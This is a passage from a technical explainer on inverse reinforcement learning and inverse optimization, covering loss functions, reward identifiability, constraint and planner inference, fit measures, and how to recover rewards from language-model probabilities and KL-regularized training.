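The best option contributes exactly 1 to the sum and every other option contributes at most 1, so with n options the second term lies between 0 and ln(n)/β. This term approaches 0 as β grows, leaving only the suboptimality loss. The bound is the same for every candidate objective, so the objective that maximizes the likelihood has an average suboptimality loss within ln(n)/β of the smallest possible.

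The normalizing term penalizes objectives under which several options tie for best, since it is at least ln(k)/β when k options tie. This penalty shrinks as β grows. The suboptimality loss has no such penalty.

For every β, maximum-entropy IRL is also exactly equivalent to minimizing a suboptimality loss for an agent that values randomness. Suppose the agent chooses a lottery over the options to maximize its expected reward plus 1/β times the lottery's entropy. The best lottery is the Boltzmann distribution. An agent that picks x̂ for certain gets no entropy, and its objective value is below the maximum by exactly the negative log-likelihood of x̂ divided by β. Li and colleagues' smoothed loss has the same form, with a quadratic term instead of entropy.

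In sequential problems, the two losses can stay far apart. Each step can add as much as ln(A)/β to the gap, where A is the number of actions, so the discounted total can reach ln(A)/(β·(1−γ)). With five actions and γ = 0.99, this maximum is about 161/β.

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) notes that the Boltzmann policy becomes the optimal policy in the same limit. An observer who minimizes the suboptimality loss therefore fits a model of a nearly perfect agent to records that contain mistakes.

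### Ninety good choices and ten bad ones

Suppose the two-task agent has p = 0.6 and always aims for the best option in situation A, but one time in ten it makes a mistake and loses a unit of the first task. The observer records (3, 1) 90 times and (2, 1) 10 times, and considers three options: (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 1). The weights are non-negative, and the observer does not know β.

Minimizing the suboptimality loss gives p = 0.5, as before. Maximizing the Boltzmann likelihood over both p and β gives p = 1 and β ≈ 2.4.

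The second answer comes from (1, 3), the option the agent never chose. Compared with (3, 1), the option (2, 1) loses p and the option (1, 3) loses 4p − 2. At p = 0.6 these losses are 0.6 and 0.4, so a Boltzmann agent would choose (1, 3) more often than (2, 1), whatever its β. In the records, the agent sometimes chose (2, 1) but never (1, 3), so the observer concludes that (1, 3) must be much worse. A larger p explains this better, and the estimate of p stops at 1 only because the weights cannot be negative.

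If the observer fixes β instead of estimating it, the answer moves between the two extremes:

| Assumed β | Estimated p |
|---|---|
| 2.4 (the best fit) | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 0.50 |

The estimate equals the true value when β is near 9, but the records give no reason to choose that β. With β = 9 and p = 0.6, the model predicts (2, 1) less than once in 200 choices. With β = 2.4 and p = 1, it predicts about 91 choices of (3, 1), eight of (2, 1) and one of (1, 3) in every hundred. These frequencies are so close to the records that checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

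The estimate of p also depends on the list of options. With all 13 whole-number options, the same records gave p ≈ 0.675. That list includes (3, 0), which the agent never chose and which would be as good as (3, 1) if p were 1.

The test does not show that either method is better in general. If the observer then chooses for the agent in situation B, an estimate of p = 0.5 leads to the right choice, (1.5, 3), while an estimate of p = 1 leads to (3, 0), which is worth 0.3 less to the agent. But an agent whose true p was 0.9, with the same habit of slipping, would have left the same records. For that agent, the estimate p = 1 leads to the right choice, and p = 0.5 leads to one worth 1.05 less.

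Maximizing the likelihood does better when its assumption about mistakes holds. A real Boltzmann agent with p = 0.6 and β = 5 chooses (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 1) about 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. With enough data, maximizing the likelihood recovers both p and β, while the suboptimality loss still gives p = 0.5. An observer who assumed that the agent's mistakes were slips would find every p between 0.5 and 1 equally likely. The three answers come from the same records and differ only because of what the observer assumes about mistakes.

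### Existence, stability and computation

Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem provide another way to compare the methods. The table includes a third approach, which returns every reward that fits.

| | Minimizing the suboptimality loss | Maximum-entropy IRL | Returning every reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, if the set of candidates is closed and bounded | Not always, because the weights can grow without limit | Yes, but perhaps only rewards that make the agent indifferent |
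| Uniqueness | Often a range of answers | One policy, but many rewards that produce it | One set |
| Stability | The estimate can jump | Good if the agent takes every action fairly often | Good for errors in the transitions, poor for rare actions |
| Computation | A linear program if there are few states | Convex for linear rewards, with a planning problem at each step | Linear inequalities, but needs the agent's action in every state |

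Maximum-entropy IRL can have no solution even with perfectly consistent data. If the agent always chooses (3, 1), raising β always increases the likelihood, so no finite β is best. The 90/10 records would also have no finite solution without the restriction to non-negative weights. The average decision is (2.9, 1), and the model can match it only by giving (1, 3) a probability of zero, which would take an infinitely negative weight on the second task. In practice the observer prevents this by adding a bound or a penalty on the weights, and that bound or penalty then determines the answer.

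The likelihood's clearest advantage is stability. Suppose we add (3, 0) to the list of options, and 89 records are (3, 1), six are (2, 1) and five are (3, 0). The suboptimality loss is smallest at p = 0.5. If one record changes from (2, 1) to (3, 0), the loss is smallest at p = 1, while the Boltzmann estimate moves only from 0.646 to 0.653.

The forward problem has a similar jump. Cao and colleagues point out that an optimal agent typically uses one action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. Adding entropy makes the action probabilities vary smoothly, so small changes in the reward affect the data. But these changes are hard to infer for rare actions. If an agent chooses between two actions and the share of one falls from 11% to 10%, the inferred gap in reward between them grows by only 0.11/β. If the share falls from 1% to zero, the inferred gap becomes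 infinite.

Both fitting problems are convex when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a solver can reliably find the best fit. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Wulfmeier and colleagues extended the maximum-entropy method to neural-network rewards, using the gap between observed and predicted features as the training signal. That fitting problem is not always convex. Convexity ensures only that the solver finds the best fit under the assumed model. In the 90/10 test, both problems were convex and the solver found both minima, but neither was at 0.6, and using 900 good choices and 100 bad ones would not have changed either result.

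### Unique estimates and identifiable objectives

A method can return a single answer even when the behaviour doesn't determine one. Suppose the agent chooses (3, 1) every time, the observer again considers three options, and β is fixed at any positive value. The likelihood then has its only maximum at p = 1, although an optimal agent with any p from 0.5 to 1 could have behaved this way. The estimate is unique because the method assumes that an agent with a lower p would sometimes have chosen (1, 3) by mistake.

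Whether the objective is identifiable is a separate question that depends on the model of the agent. For a true Boltzmann agent, how often it takes (3, 1) relative to (2, 1) determines β·p, and how often it takes (3, 1) relative to (1, 3) determines β·(4p − 2). These two values together determine p and β. For an agent that always chooses optimally, no amount of data from situation A can narrow p to less than the range from 0.5 to 1.

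In sequential problems, the entropy term ensures that each reward has exactly one best policy. But that policy does not determine the reward, because one number per state can still be chosen freely.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Skalse and Abate identify exactly which rewards an observer who knows the agent's whole policy cannot tell apart. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Besides potential shaping, this allows a further ambiguity that they call *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin behaves the same whether both outcomes give it nothing or heads wins it 1,000 and tails loses it 1,000.

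For Boltzmann agents and maximum-entropy agents with known parameters, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. These changes do not affect how the reward ranks policies in the same environment. An observer with the right model can therefore learn the agent's complete ranking of policies, including how it compares policies it would never follow.

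Optimal behaviour only partly determines the reward. If the agent uses every optimal action in each state, the observer learns which policies are optimal, but generally not how the other policies rank under the reward. If the agent takes only one of several optimal actions, the observer cannot even be sure which policies are optimal.

None of the three models guarantees that the learned reward will work elsewhere. To measure the error, Skalse and Abate remove shaping and redistribution from the learned and true rewards, scale what is left of each to length one, and take half the distance between the results. This halved distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst-case loss from using one reward in place of the other is small if and only if the halved distance is small.

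They then prove that after any change to the transitions, however small, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same holds for any change to the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. For example, if the coin comes up heads 51% of the time instead of 50%, the toss that was worth nothing on average is now worth 20. It would be worth more with larger stakes, and stakes of any size fit the behaviour seen with the fair coin.

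These results concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour. If the observer has reason to think that rewards are no larger than some bound, a tiny change in the coin can do only limited damage. A penalty on large rewards has a similar effect, but that protection comes from the prior and not from the behaviour, which fits the large rewards just as well.

### How wrong the model may be

Real agents never match these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate also ask which errors are harmless when the observer assumes one model and the agent follows another. The observer may need the learned reward to have the right optimal policies, or may need the stronger guarantee that it ranks all policies correctly.

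| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Include a wrong entropy weight α, but have no simple description | A wrong α |

The 90/10 test shows the difference between the last two columns. The agent took its best option most often, and the Boltzmann estimate p = 1 does put (3, 1) first. But the agent, with p = 0.6, prefers (1, 3) to (2, 1), while an agent with p = 1 has the opposite preference. The observer would recommend the right option from this list but choose wrongly if (3, 1) became unavailable. (Strictly, the theorem also requires the agent to choose (1, 3) occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an unseen action as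 a rare one.)

The maximum-entropy model is less closely tied to the optimal policies because the action its agents take most often can be suboptimal. They may prefer a state with many acceptable options to one with a single excellent option.

Errors about the environment are worse, because if the observer is even slightly wrong about the transitions or the discount factor, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees between the standardized rewards). Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a policy.

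Skalse and Abate also show that for Boltzmann, maximum-entropy and all other continuous models, a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the reward. The proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent. If an agent takes one action 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%, an error of one percentage point in the observed frequencies reverses its apparent preference. They acknowledge that such agents may be unlikely, and suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size.

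Experiments are less discouraging than the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that used several models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

### Learning the whole set of rewards

Since behaviour leaves so many rewards open, some researchers estimate the entire *feasible reward set*, which is what inverse optimization calls the inverse-feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much data this takes. The observer can query any state, and each query returns the expert's action there and a sample of where a chosen action leads. With S states, A actions and H time steps, getting every reward in the set right to within ε with probability 1 − δ takes a number of samples of order

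(H³·S·A/ε²)·(ln(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every state and action equally often requires as few samples as any method can, up to logarithmic factors. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of samples by eight.

Metelli and colleagues also prove that small errors in the estimated transitions move the set only slightly. The proof treats errors about the policy differently. Because an optimal agent takes only optimal actions, the set depends on whether the agent ever takes an action, not how often, and a single slip has the same effect as a regular habit. If a slip leads the observer to misclassify even one action, the bound on the error is at least 1, for rewards between −1 and 1, so the guarantee is useful for agents that never make mistakes.

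Three common ways of narrowing the set also destroy its stability: requiring that the reward dep ​end only on the state, that it stay the same over time, or that the agent's choice beat every alternative by a fixed margin. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, the agent's action leads to one of two states with a probability close to one half. The agent seems to prefer the first state if the observer's estimate is slightly above one half, and the second if it is slightly below. A tiny bonus for the action can offset this error when rewards can depend on the action, but when they depend only on the state, the inferred preference has to reverse. Ng and Russell's program uses rewards that depend only on the state and favours wide margins. Both help it choose an informative reward but can make the choice sensitive to small errors.

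Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that the feasible set is impractical to learn for large problems. Learning it takes at least one query to the expert per state, even when a few known features determine the rewards and transitions, a structure that makes ordinary reinforcement learning efficient in huge state spaces. Their proof uses a problem with two actions, where the reward is a single weight on taking the first action. Any non-negative weight fits an expert that takes the first action everywhere, but only a weight of zero fits one that takes the second action in one state and the first everywhere else. An observer who has seen the first action in every state but one therefore cannot tell which set is correct.

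Instead of sorting rewards into those that fit exactly and those that do not, Lazzati and colleagues grade each reward by the expert's suboptimality loss under it, a measure that inverse optimization already used. For example, an expert might eat a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. The feasible set excludes both, though the first is almost right.

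The observer proposes a reward, and the algorithm checks whether its loss is below a threshold. With d features, learning enough about the transitions takes on the order of (H⁵·d/ε²)·(d + ln(1/δ)) samples, regardless of the number of states. The zero reward still passes every test, but this is less of a problem when the observer is checking a specific hypothesis about the agent than when an algorithm picks the reward with the lowest loss.

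### Several imperfect agents

The suboptimality loss can also be used to combine evidence from agents that all make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assumes the observer can put an upper limit on each agent's suboptimality. Each limit is a linear constraint on the reward, and the observer keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding an agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it. In some cases the set narrows to the rewards that make the truly best policy optimal, even though no agent in the data comes close to that policy.

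The paper compares this approach with maximum-entropy IRL on a grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one test, each agent knows about a single portal and ignores the rest. The researchers measure how far the best possible policy falls short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of agents rises from one to 20, this error falls from 0.389 to 0.043 for the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum-entropy IRL. Nineteen of the 20 agents ignore any given portal, so a method that fits the pooled behaviour infers that they want to ignore portals.

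The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The new method is given a limit on each agent's suboptimality, while the maximum-entropy method runs with β fixed at 1. The error measure would also give a perfect score to a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. The new method avoids constant rewards by maximizing the gap between the agents and a deliberately poor policy, but its score does not measure how informative its rewards are.

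*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that learning the feasible set takes more data when the observer sees one optimal agent and several worse ones than when it sees the optimal agent alone.

### Several environments or discount factors

Watching the same agent in a different environment can remove ambiguity that more data from the same environment cannot. The presence reward (for being at the shelf) and the penalty reward (for idling at the dock or leaving the shelf) make the warehouse robot behave identically until the conveyor belt and the blocked aisle are introduced. After that, observing the robot once at the dock is enough to rule out one of the rewards.

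Cao and colleagues' results on identification concern agents whose forward problem includes entropy. For such an agent, the reward satisfies

r(s, a) = (1/β)·ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·(the expected v of the next state),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the observer knows the policy, β, γ and the transitions, only the values v are missing. A second environment gives another equation for the same reward, with its own policy, transitions and values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action, and two unknown values for each state.

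Adding a constant to the reward never changes the behaviour, so the equations always leave at least one degree of freedom. With S states, they determine the reward up to that constant exactly when 2S − 1 of them are independent. The original warehouse and the one with the conveyor belt meet this condition, because three of the robot's four equations are independent. Two environments that differ only in a few states may not meet it. Lazzati and colleagues cite Rolland and colleagues (2022) for the related approach of combining demonstrations from several experts.

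A change in the discount factor can serve the same purpose, but only if the robot makes mistakes, because a perfectly optimal robot drives to the shelf and stays there under both rewards, whatever the discount factor. At the dock, waiting once and then acting optimally lowers the robot's discounted return by γ under the presence reward and by 0.5 under the penalty reward. These losses are equal when γ = 0.5, so a robot that follows the Boltzmann model with β = 4 waits about 12% of the time under either reward. When γ = 0.9, it still waits about 12% of the time under the penalty reward, but only 2.7% under the presence reward.

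This works only if the observer knows both discount factors. Suppose the robot has the presence reward and its discount factor is still 0.5, but the observer believes it has risen to 0.9. The robot goes on waiting 12% of the time, so the observer concludes that the robot has the penalty reward.

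## Unknown constraints, beliefs and planning methods

In situation A, the two-task agent could spend up to 3 units of effort on each task and 4 in total. It chose (3, 1), and the observer concluded that p, the agent's weight on the first task, was at least 0.5. This conclusion requires the observer's list of limits to be complete, the agent's beliefs about its options to be accurate, and the agent to be trying to choose the best one. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent with a much lower p may have made the same choice.

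### Limits the observer cannot see

Suppose the agent could spend at most 1 unit on the second task, but the observer did not know this. The choice (3, 1) then gives the agent as much as possible of both tasks, so it is optimal for every p from 0 to 1.

The agent spent 3 units on the second task in situation B, so a limit of 1 cannot have applied in both situations. If the limit applied only in situation A, the choice in A gives no information about p, and the choice in B alone is consistent with any p from 0 to 2/3.

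Inverse optimization can estimate constraints as well as objectives. In *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, Chan and Kaw (2018) keep the size of each limit fixed and adjust its coefficients, the amounts of the resource that one unit of each activity uses. Any decision on the boundary of the allowed region is optimal for some non-zero objective, so an observer who can change the coefficients freely can always get an exact fit. Chan and Kaw choose the smallest change from a prior estimate of the coefficients. The inferred objective is then perpendicular to the side that moved. If the observer restricts the coefficients and no exact fit exists, the method minimizes the remaining suboptimality instead.

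No p makes a single record of (2, 1) in situation A optimal under the known limits. Either of two equally small changes to the coefficients would make it optimal. Changing the shared limit to 1.4·x1 + 1.2·x2 ≤ 4 gives p ≈ 0.54, while changing the first task's own limit to 1.4·x1 + 0.2·x2 ≤ 3 gives p ≈ 0.88.

Chan and Kaw also consider agents that leave a safety margin, as radiotherapy planners do because organs move when a patient breathes. If the two-task agent plans for each unit of the first task to use as much as 1.5 units of the shared budget, then (2, 1) uses the whole budget in the worst case, and p is 0.6. The record is the same each time, but the estimate of p depends on which limit the observer doubts.

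Estimating the objective together with the constraint limits causes a similar problem. Complementary slackness requires each constraint's multiplier times its unused amount to be zero, and now both factors are unknown. Chan and colleagues describe a method that adds a binary variable for each constraint to determine whether the multiplier or the unused amount is zero. Five constraints give 32 combinations, and several may explain the same decision with different objectives.

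The problem is easier if the observer already knows the objective. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, look for limits that allow every observed decision and make the best observed decision optimal. Suppose the observer knows that p = 0.2 and sees only the choice (3, 1). This choice earns 1.4, while (1, 3) would have earned 2.6, so an unseen limit must have ruled out (1, 3) and everything else that earns more than 1.4.

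The largest region that fits therefore contains every option within the known limits that earns at most 1.4. The smallest contains only the observed decisions and weighted averages of them. The limit x2 ≤ 1 gives a region between these two, so the observer cannot tell whether the agent could have chosen (0, 1.5), which earns 1.2. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) points out that examples of unacceptable decisions would help here, because they show what the region must exclude.

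Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh warn that leaving the objective unknown as well would make the problem "more relaxed and less practical". The observer could then suppose that (3, 1) was the agent's only option, and every objective would fit.

### Constraints in sequential problems

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is the same problem for agents that make a sequence of decisions. Most of these methods assume the reward is known and infer which states or actions the expert had to avoid (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). They find the best policy under the current constraints, forbid states or actions that appear in this policy's behaviour but not in the expert's, and repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

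Methods that infer constraints from behaviour need a regularizer, because forbidding everything the expert never did would always explain the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the few constraints that best explain why the expert passed up high rewards. For example, a patch of ground is probably off limits if the expert takes a long detour around it, but the expert's absence is only weak evidence of a constraint if no good route crosses the patch.

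An expert that avoids a route may be obeying a constraint or avoiding a penalty, and the two explanations predict different behaviour. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a direct route earns 10 and a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. The observer can infer either that the direct route is forbidden or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces its value to 8.5. If the detour's reward later falls to 8, an expert facing the penalty will switch to the direct route, while an expert under the constraint will keep taking the detour.

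Watching several agents can help separate the two explanations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that constraints such as speed limits often apply to every agent in an environment. If drivers with different destinations all slow down at the same point, a shared limit is more plausible than a shared preference for driving slowly there. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) tests a method that does not require knowing what the demonstrators wanted. On random grids, the method's policies consistently satisfied the constraints, even after the researchers changed the goals.

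An inferred constraint may still fail to transfer to a different system. A careful driver avoids hitting a wall, but also avoids being two metres from it at high speed, when a crash is already inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that constraint inference methods approximate the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. A car with better brakes has fewer such states, so a constraint learned from a car with worse brakes would be too strict for it. The paper suggests learning a constraint from each of several different systems and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid.

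### Mistaken beliefs

Now suppose the observer knows all the limits, but the agent wrongly believes that half of any effort it puts into the second task is wasted. Its true p is 0.4, so it values the second task more than the first. Because of its false belief, it maximizes 0.4·x1 + 0.3·x2 and picks (3, 1) in situation A. In situation B it picks (1.5, 3), because two units of the second task still seem worth more than one of the first.

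An agent with accurate beliefs and p = 4/7 (about 0.57) makes the same choices. Its weights are also in the ratio 4 to 3, so the two agents behave identically under any limits on effort.

The agent's choices depend only on how much it values a task multiplied by how much it expects its effort to achieve. If the observer has no idea what share of its effort on the second task the agent considers wasted, the choices in A and B fit any p above 0 and up to 2/3.

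An observer who wants to help the agent needs to know which explanation is right. An observer who assumes p = 4/7 would choose (3, 1) for the agent in situation A. If the agent actually has p = 0.4, that choice is worth 1.8 to it, while (1, 3) is worth 2.2. The observer can find out which explanation is right by convincing the agent that its effort is not wasted. An agent with p = 0.4 then switches to (1, 3), while an agent with p = 4/7 already knew this and does not change its behaviour.

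### Planners and rewards

An agent's behaviour depends on its objective and beliefs, and also on how far ahead it looks, which options it overlooks and what mistakes it tends to make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, combine everything except the objective in a *planner*, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with an agent's behaviour if the planner returns the agent's policy when given that reward function.

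Even an observer who knows the whole policy cannot work back to the reward, because every reward has a compatible planner, namely one that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. For the two-task agent, the compatible pairs include:

- a planner that always picks the best option, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4;
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with weights of −0.6 and −0.4;
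- a planner that makes these choices whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero.

More varied environments do not remove this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces uncertainty about an expert's reward by choosing the environments in which to observe the expert. The method needs significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that works in new environments. But an agent with the opposite reward that always chose the worst policy for that reward would behave identically to the expert in every environment the method could choose.

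When many hypotheses fit the data, a preference for simple ones usually helps. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. They show that it does not single out the right pair:

1. Given any compatible pair, a short piece of code can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
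2. Another short piece of code can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One example is the zero reward with a planner that ignores it. Another is a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that looks only one step ahead.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward also takes very little code. A person's values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple when each is paired with a suitable planner.

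The meaning of "slightly" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, and researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a human is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify the exact size of each bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The tie in complexity between a person's values and the opposite values does not depend on this conjecture.

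The result allows goals to leave clear traces in behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a chess engine's moves may well include a search for winning positions. But the observer can call the whole program the planner and set the reward to zero, with hardly any increase in the description's length. Both descriptions predict the same moves, so testing predictions about the engine cannot distinguish them.

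### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that do not come from observation. People evidently share some such assumptions, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

Even a weak assumption about how the agent plans can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. For example, assuming that the agent takes its best option more often than any other excludes the planner that always picks the worst option. If the agent chose (3, 1) 90 times and (2, 1) ten times, the assumption also implies that p ≥ 0.5. Narrowing the range of p further requires a more specific assumption, such as the Boltzmann model, which is more likely to be wrong. Skalse and Abate showed that some small errors in the model can badly distort the inferred reward.

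Many human mistakes are also systematic. If someone puts off going to the dentist every week, an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that this person does not care about their teeth. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can correct only for biases that the researchers thought to include.

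The observer can instead watch the agent on tasks where the reward is already known. If somebody pays the two-task agent only for the second task in situation A, and it puts 3 units into that task, the observer can rule out that it is choosing the worst option. With enough such tasks, the observer could learn the planner and use it to infer unknown rewards. A 2019 paper reports learning a planner this way, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first try. The planner started out almost rational and then adapted to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

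This approach assumes that the agent really wants the reward on the known tasks, and that it plans the same way on the others. The first assumption can fail because, for example, a parent who is supposed to be trying to win at chess may let their child win. The second can fail because biases vary between tasks. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner learned from people's choices about one would mispredict their choices about the other.

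The observer may also know how the agent works. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards, depending on what she believes. She may want the money and think, given the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the tens.

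If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. The code is new evidence that can distinguish agents that behave identically in every situation, which neither of the other approaches can do without further assumptions.

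However, the observer has to be sure that the variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in a brain or a trained neural network have no names, so somebody first has to work out what each part represents.

Knowing where an agent came from is less conclusive. Some researchers explain human biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved. If they are right, the observer would know a lot about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this explanation wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for.

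### Measuring how well an objective fits

An observer who has settled on a model of the agent can still ask how well the inferred objective explains its decisions. The loss alone is hard to interpret, because it depends on the units and on the size of the allowed region. For a single decision in a linear problem, Chan, Lee and Terekhov therefore define the *coefficient of complementarity*:

ρ = 1 − (the distance from the decision to the nearest side) / (the average distance to all the sides).

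The distance to a side is the distance to the nearest allowed point on it. Each side represents one candidate objective, the one perpendicular to it, so the denominator is the average error of an observer who picks one of these objectives at random.

Consider the record (2, 1) in situation A. The allowed region has five sides, but two of them represent objectives under which the agent dislikes a task. Chan, Lee and Terekhov recommend leaving out objectives that make no sense in the application, so three sides remain:

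| Side | Objective | Distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 3 | p = 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 3 | p = 0 | 2.24 |
| x1 + x2 = 4 | p = 0.5 | 0.71 |

The average distance is 1.31, so ρ = 1 − 0.71/1.31 ≈ 0.46.

Computing ρ exactly requires solving one convex problem per side. An approximation that takes less computation ignores the other constraints when measuring the distance to each side. In the example, this shortens the distance to x2 = 3 from 2.24 to 2 and gives a value of 0.43. The approximation is never higher than ρ and is usually close to it, but in extreme cases it can be near 0 when ρ is near 1. If the observer measures error by suboptimality instead of distance, the two values are identical.

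The measure resembles R² in regression, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. Both compare a model with a crude baseline, don't depend on the units, and are highest for the estimate that minimizes the corresponding error. Adding a free parameter to the model can't lower either one, so both can reward overfitting. Chan, Lee and Terekhov add that, as with R², no single threshold separates good fits from bad ones.

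A high ρ is weak evidence that the agent pursues the inferred objective. Every optimal decision has a ρ of 1, so the choice (3, 1) has a ρ of 1 for any p from 0.5 to 1. Even an agent that picks corners at random will usually have a ρ of 1.

A high ρ can also come with a poor estimate. The average of the 100 records from situation A, (2.9, 1), has a ρ of 0.93, but its best-fitting p of 0.5 may be far from the true value. If the observer can invent constraints, ρ becomes meaningless, because an unseen limit of x1 ≤ 2 would raise the ρ of (2, 1) from 0.46 to 1.

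Predicting new choices is a harder test. An observer who settles on a value of p after situations A and B can predict the choice in situation C. An agent that chooses at random will usually fail a series of such tests. Researchers have run related consistency tests on language models. But an agent can pass every prediction test while serving somebody else's objective. If an employee always follows a manager's instructions, an observer who sees only the employee's decisions will infer the manager's objective. That objective will predict the employee's choices well until the manager leaves.

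## Applying the methods to language models and trained agents

An observer has much more control over an AI system's situation than over a person's. Someone studying an employee, for example, can rarely make the manager leave just to see what the employee does next. With a language model, the observer can write the questions and ask the same one a thousand times. Each run starts afresh unless the developer has given the model a memory, whereas a person would remember their earlier choices. The observer may also have access to *checkpoints*, the versions of the model saved during training.

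Sometimes the observer can read the model's probabilities too. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible token, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. If a model has to answer "A" or "B" and picks "A" with a probability of 73%, the gap is about 1. Estimating this gap from samples with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 500 runs, but the observer can read it from a single run. Rare choices are also easier to study, because the observer can read a probability of one in a million as easily as a probability of a half.

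*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) identifies preferences from logit gaps and argues that, in this sense, a language model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's. It notes that single-token answers reflect quick associations rather than step-by-step reasoning. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, so the observer has to estimate it by sampling.

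### Inverting a training run

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make it write answers that earn a high reward. In the second stage they often penalize the model for departing from a *reference model*, typically the version from before that stage. For a single prompt, the training problem is

maximize the sum over y of π(y)·r(y) − β·(the sum over y of π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

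where y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The second sum, the *KL divergence*, measures how far the two models are apart. Papers on language models write β for the weight of the penalty, and this section does the same. This β plays the role of 1/β in the Boltzmann model of earlier sections.

The problem is convex, and its main constraint is that the probabilities add up to one. If μ is the multiplier for that constraint, the optimum satisfies

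r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − μ = 0.

An observer who knows both models can solve this for the reward:

r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

The constant is β + μ, which is the same for every answer to a prompt but can differ between prompts.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Training raises the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the other from 0.8 to 0.4. The first answer's reward is then higher by

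β·(ln 3 − ln 0.5) = β·ln 6,

which is 0.18 if β = 0.1 and 1.79 if β = 1. A heavier penalty makes the same change in behaviour evidence of a larger reward.

The comparison with the reference model is essential. If training raises the probability of one of two possible answers from 1% to 10%, the trained model still gives the other answer nine times as often. An observer who saw only the trained model would conclude that it prefers the more common answer, but the rarer answer has the higher reward, by β·ln 11.

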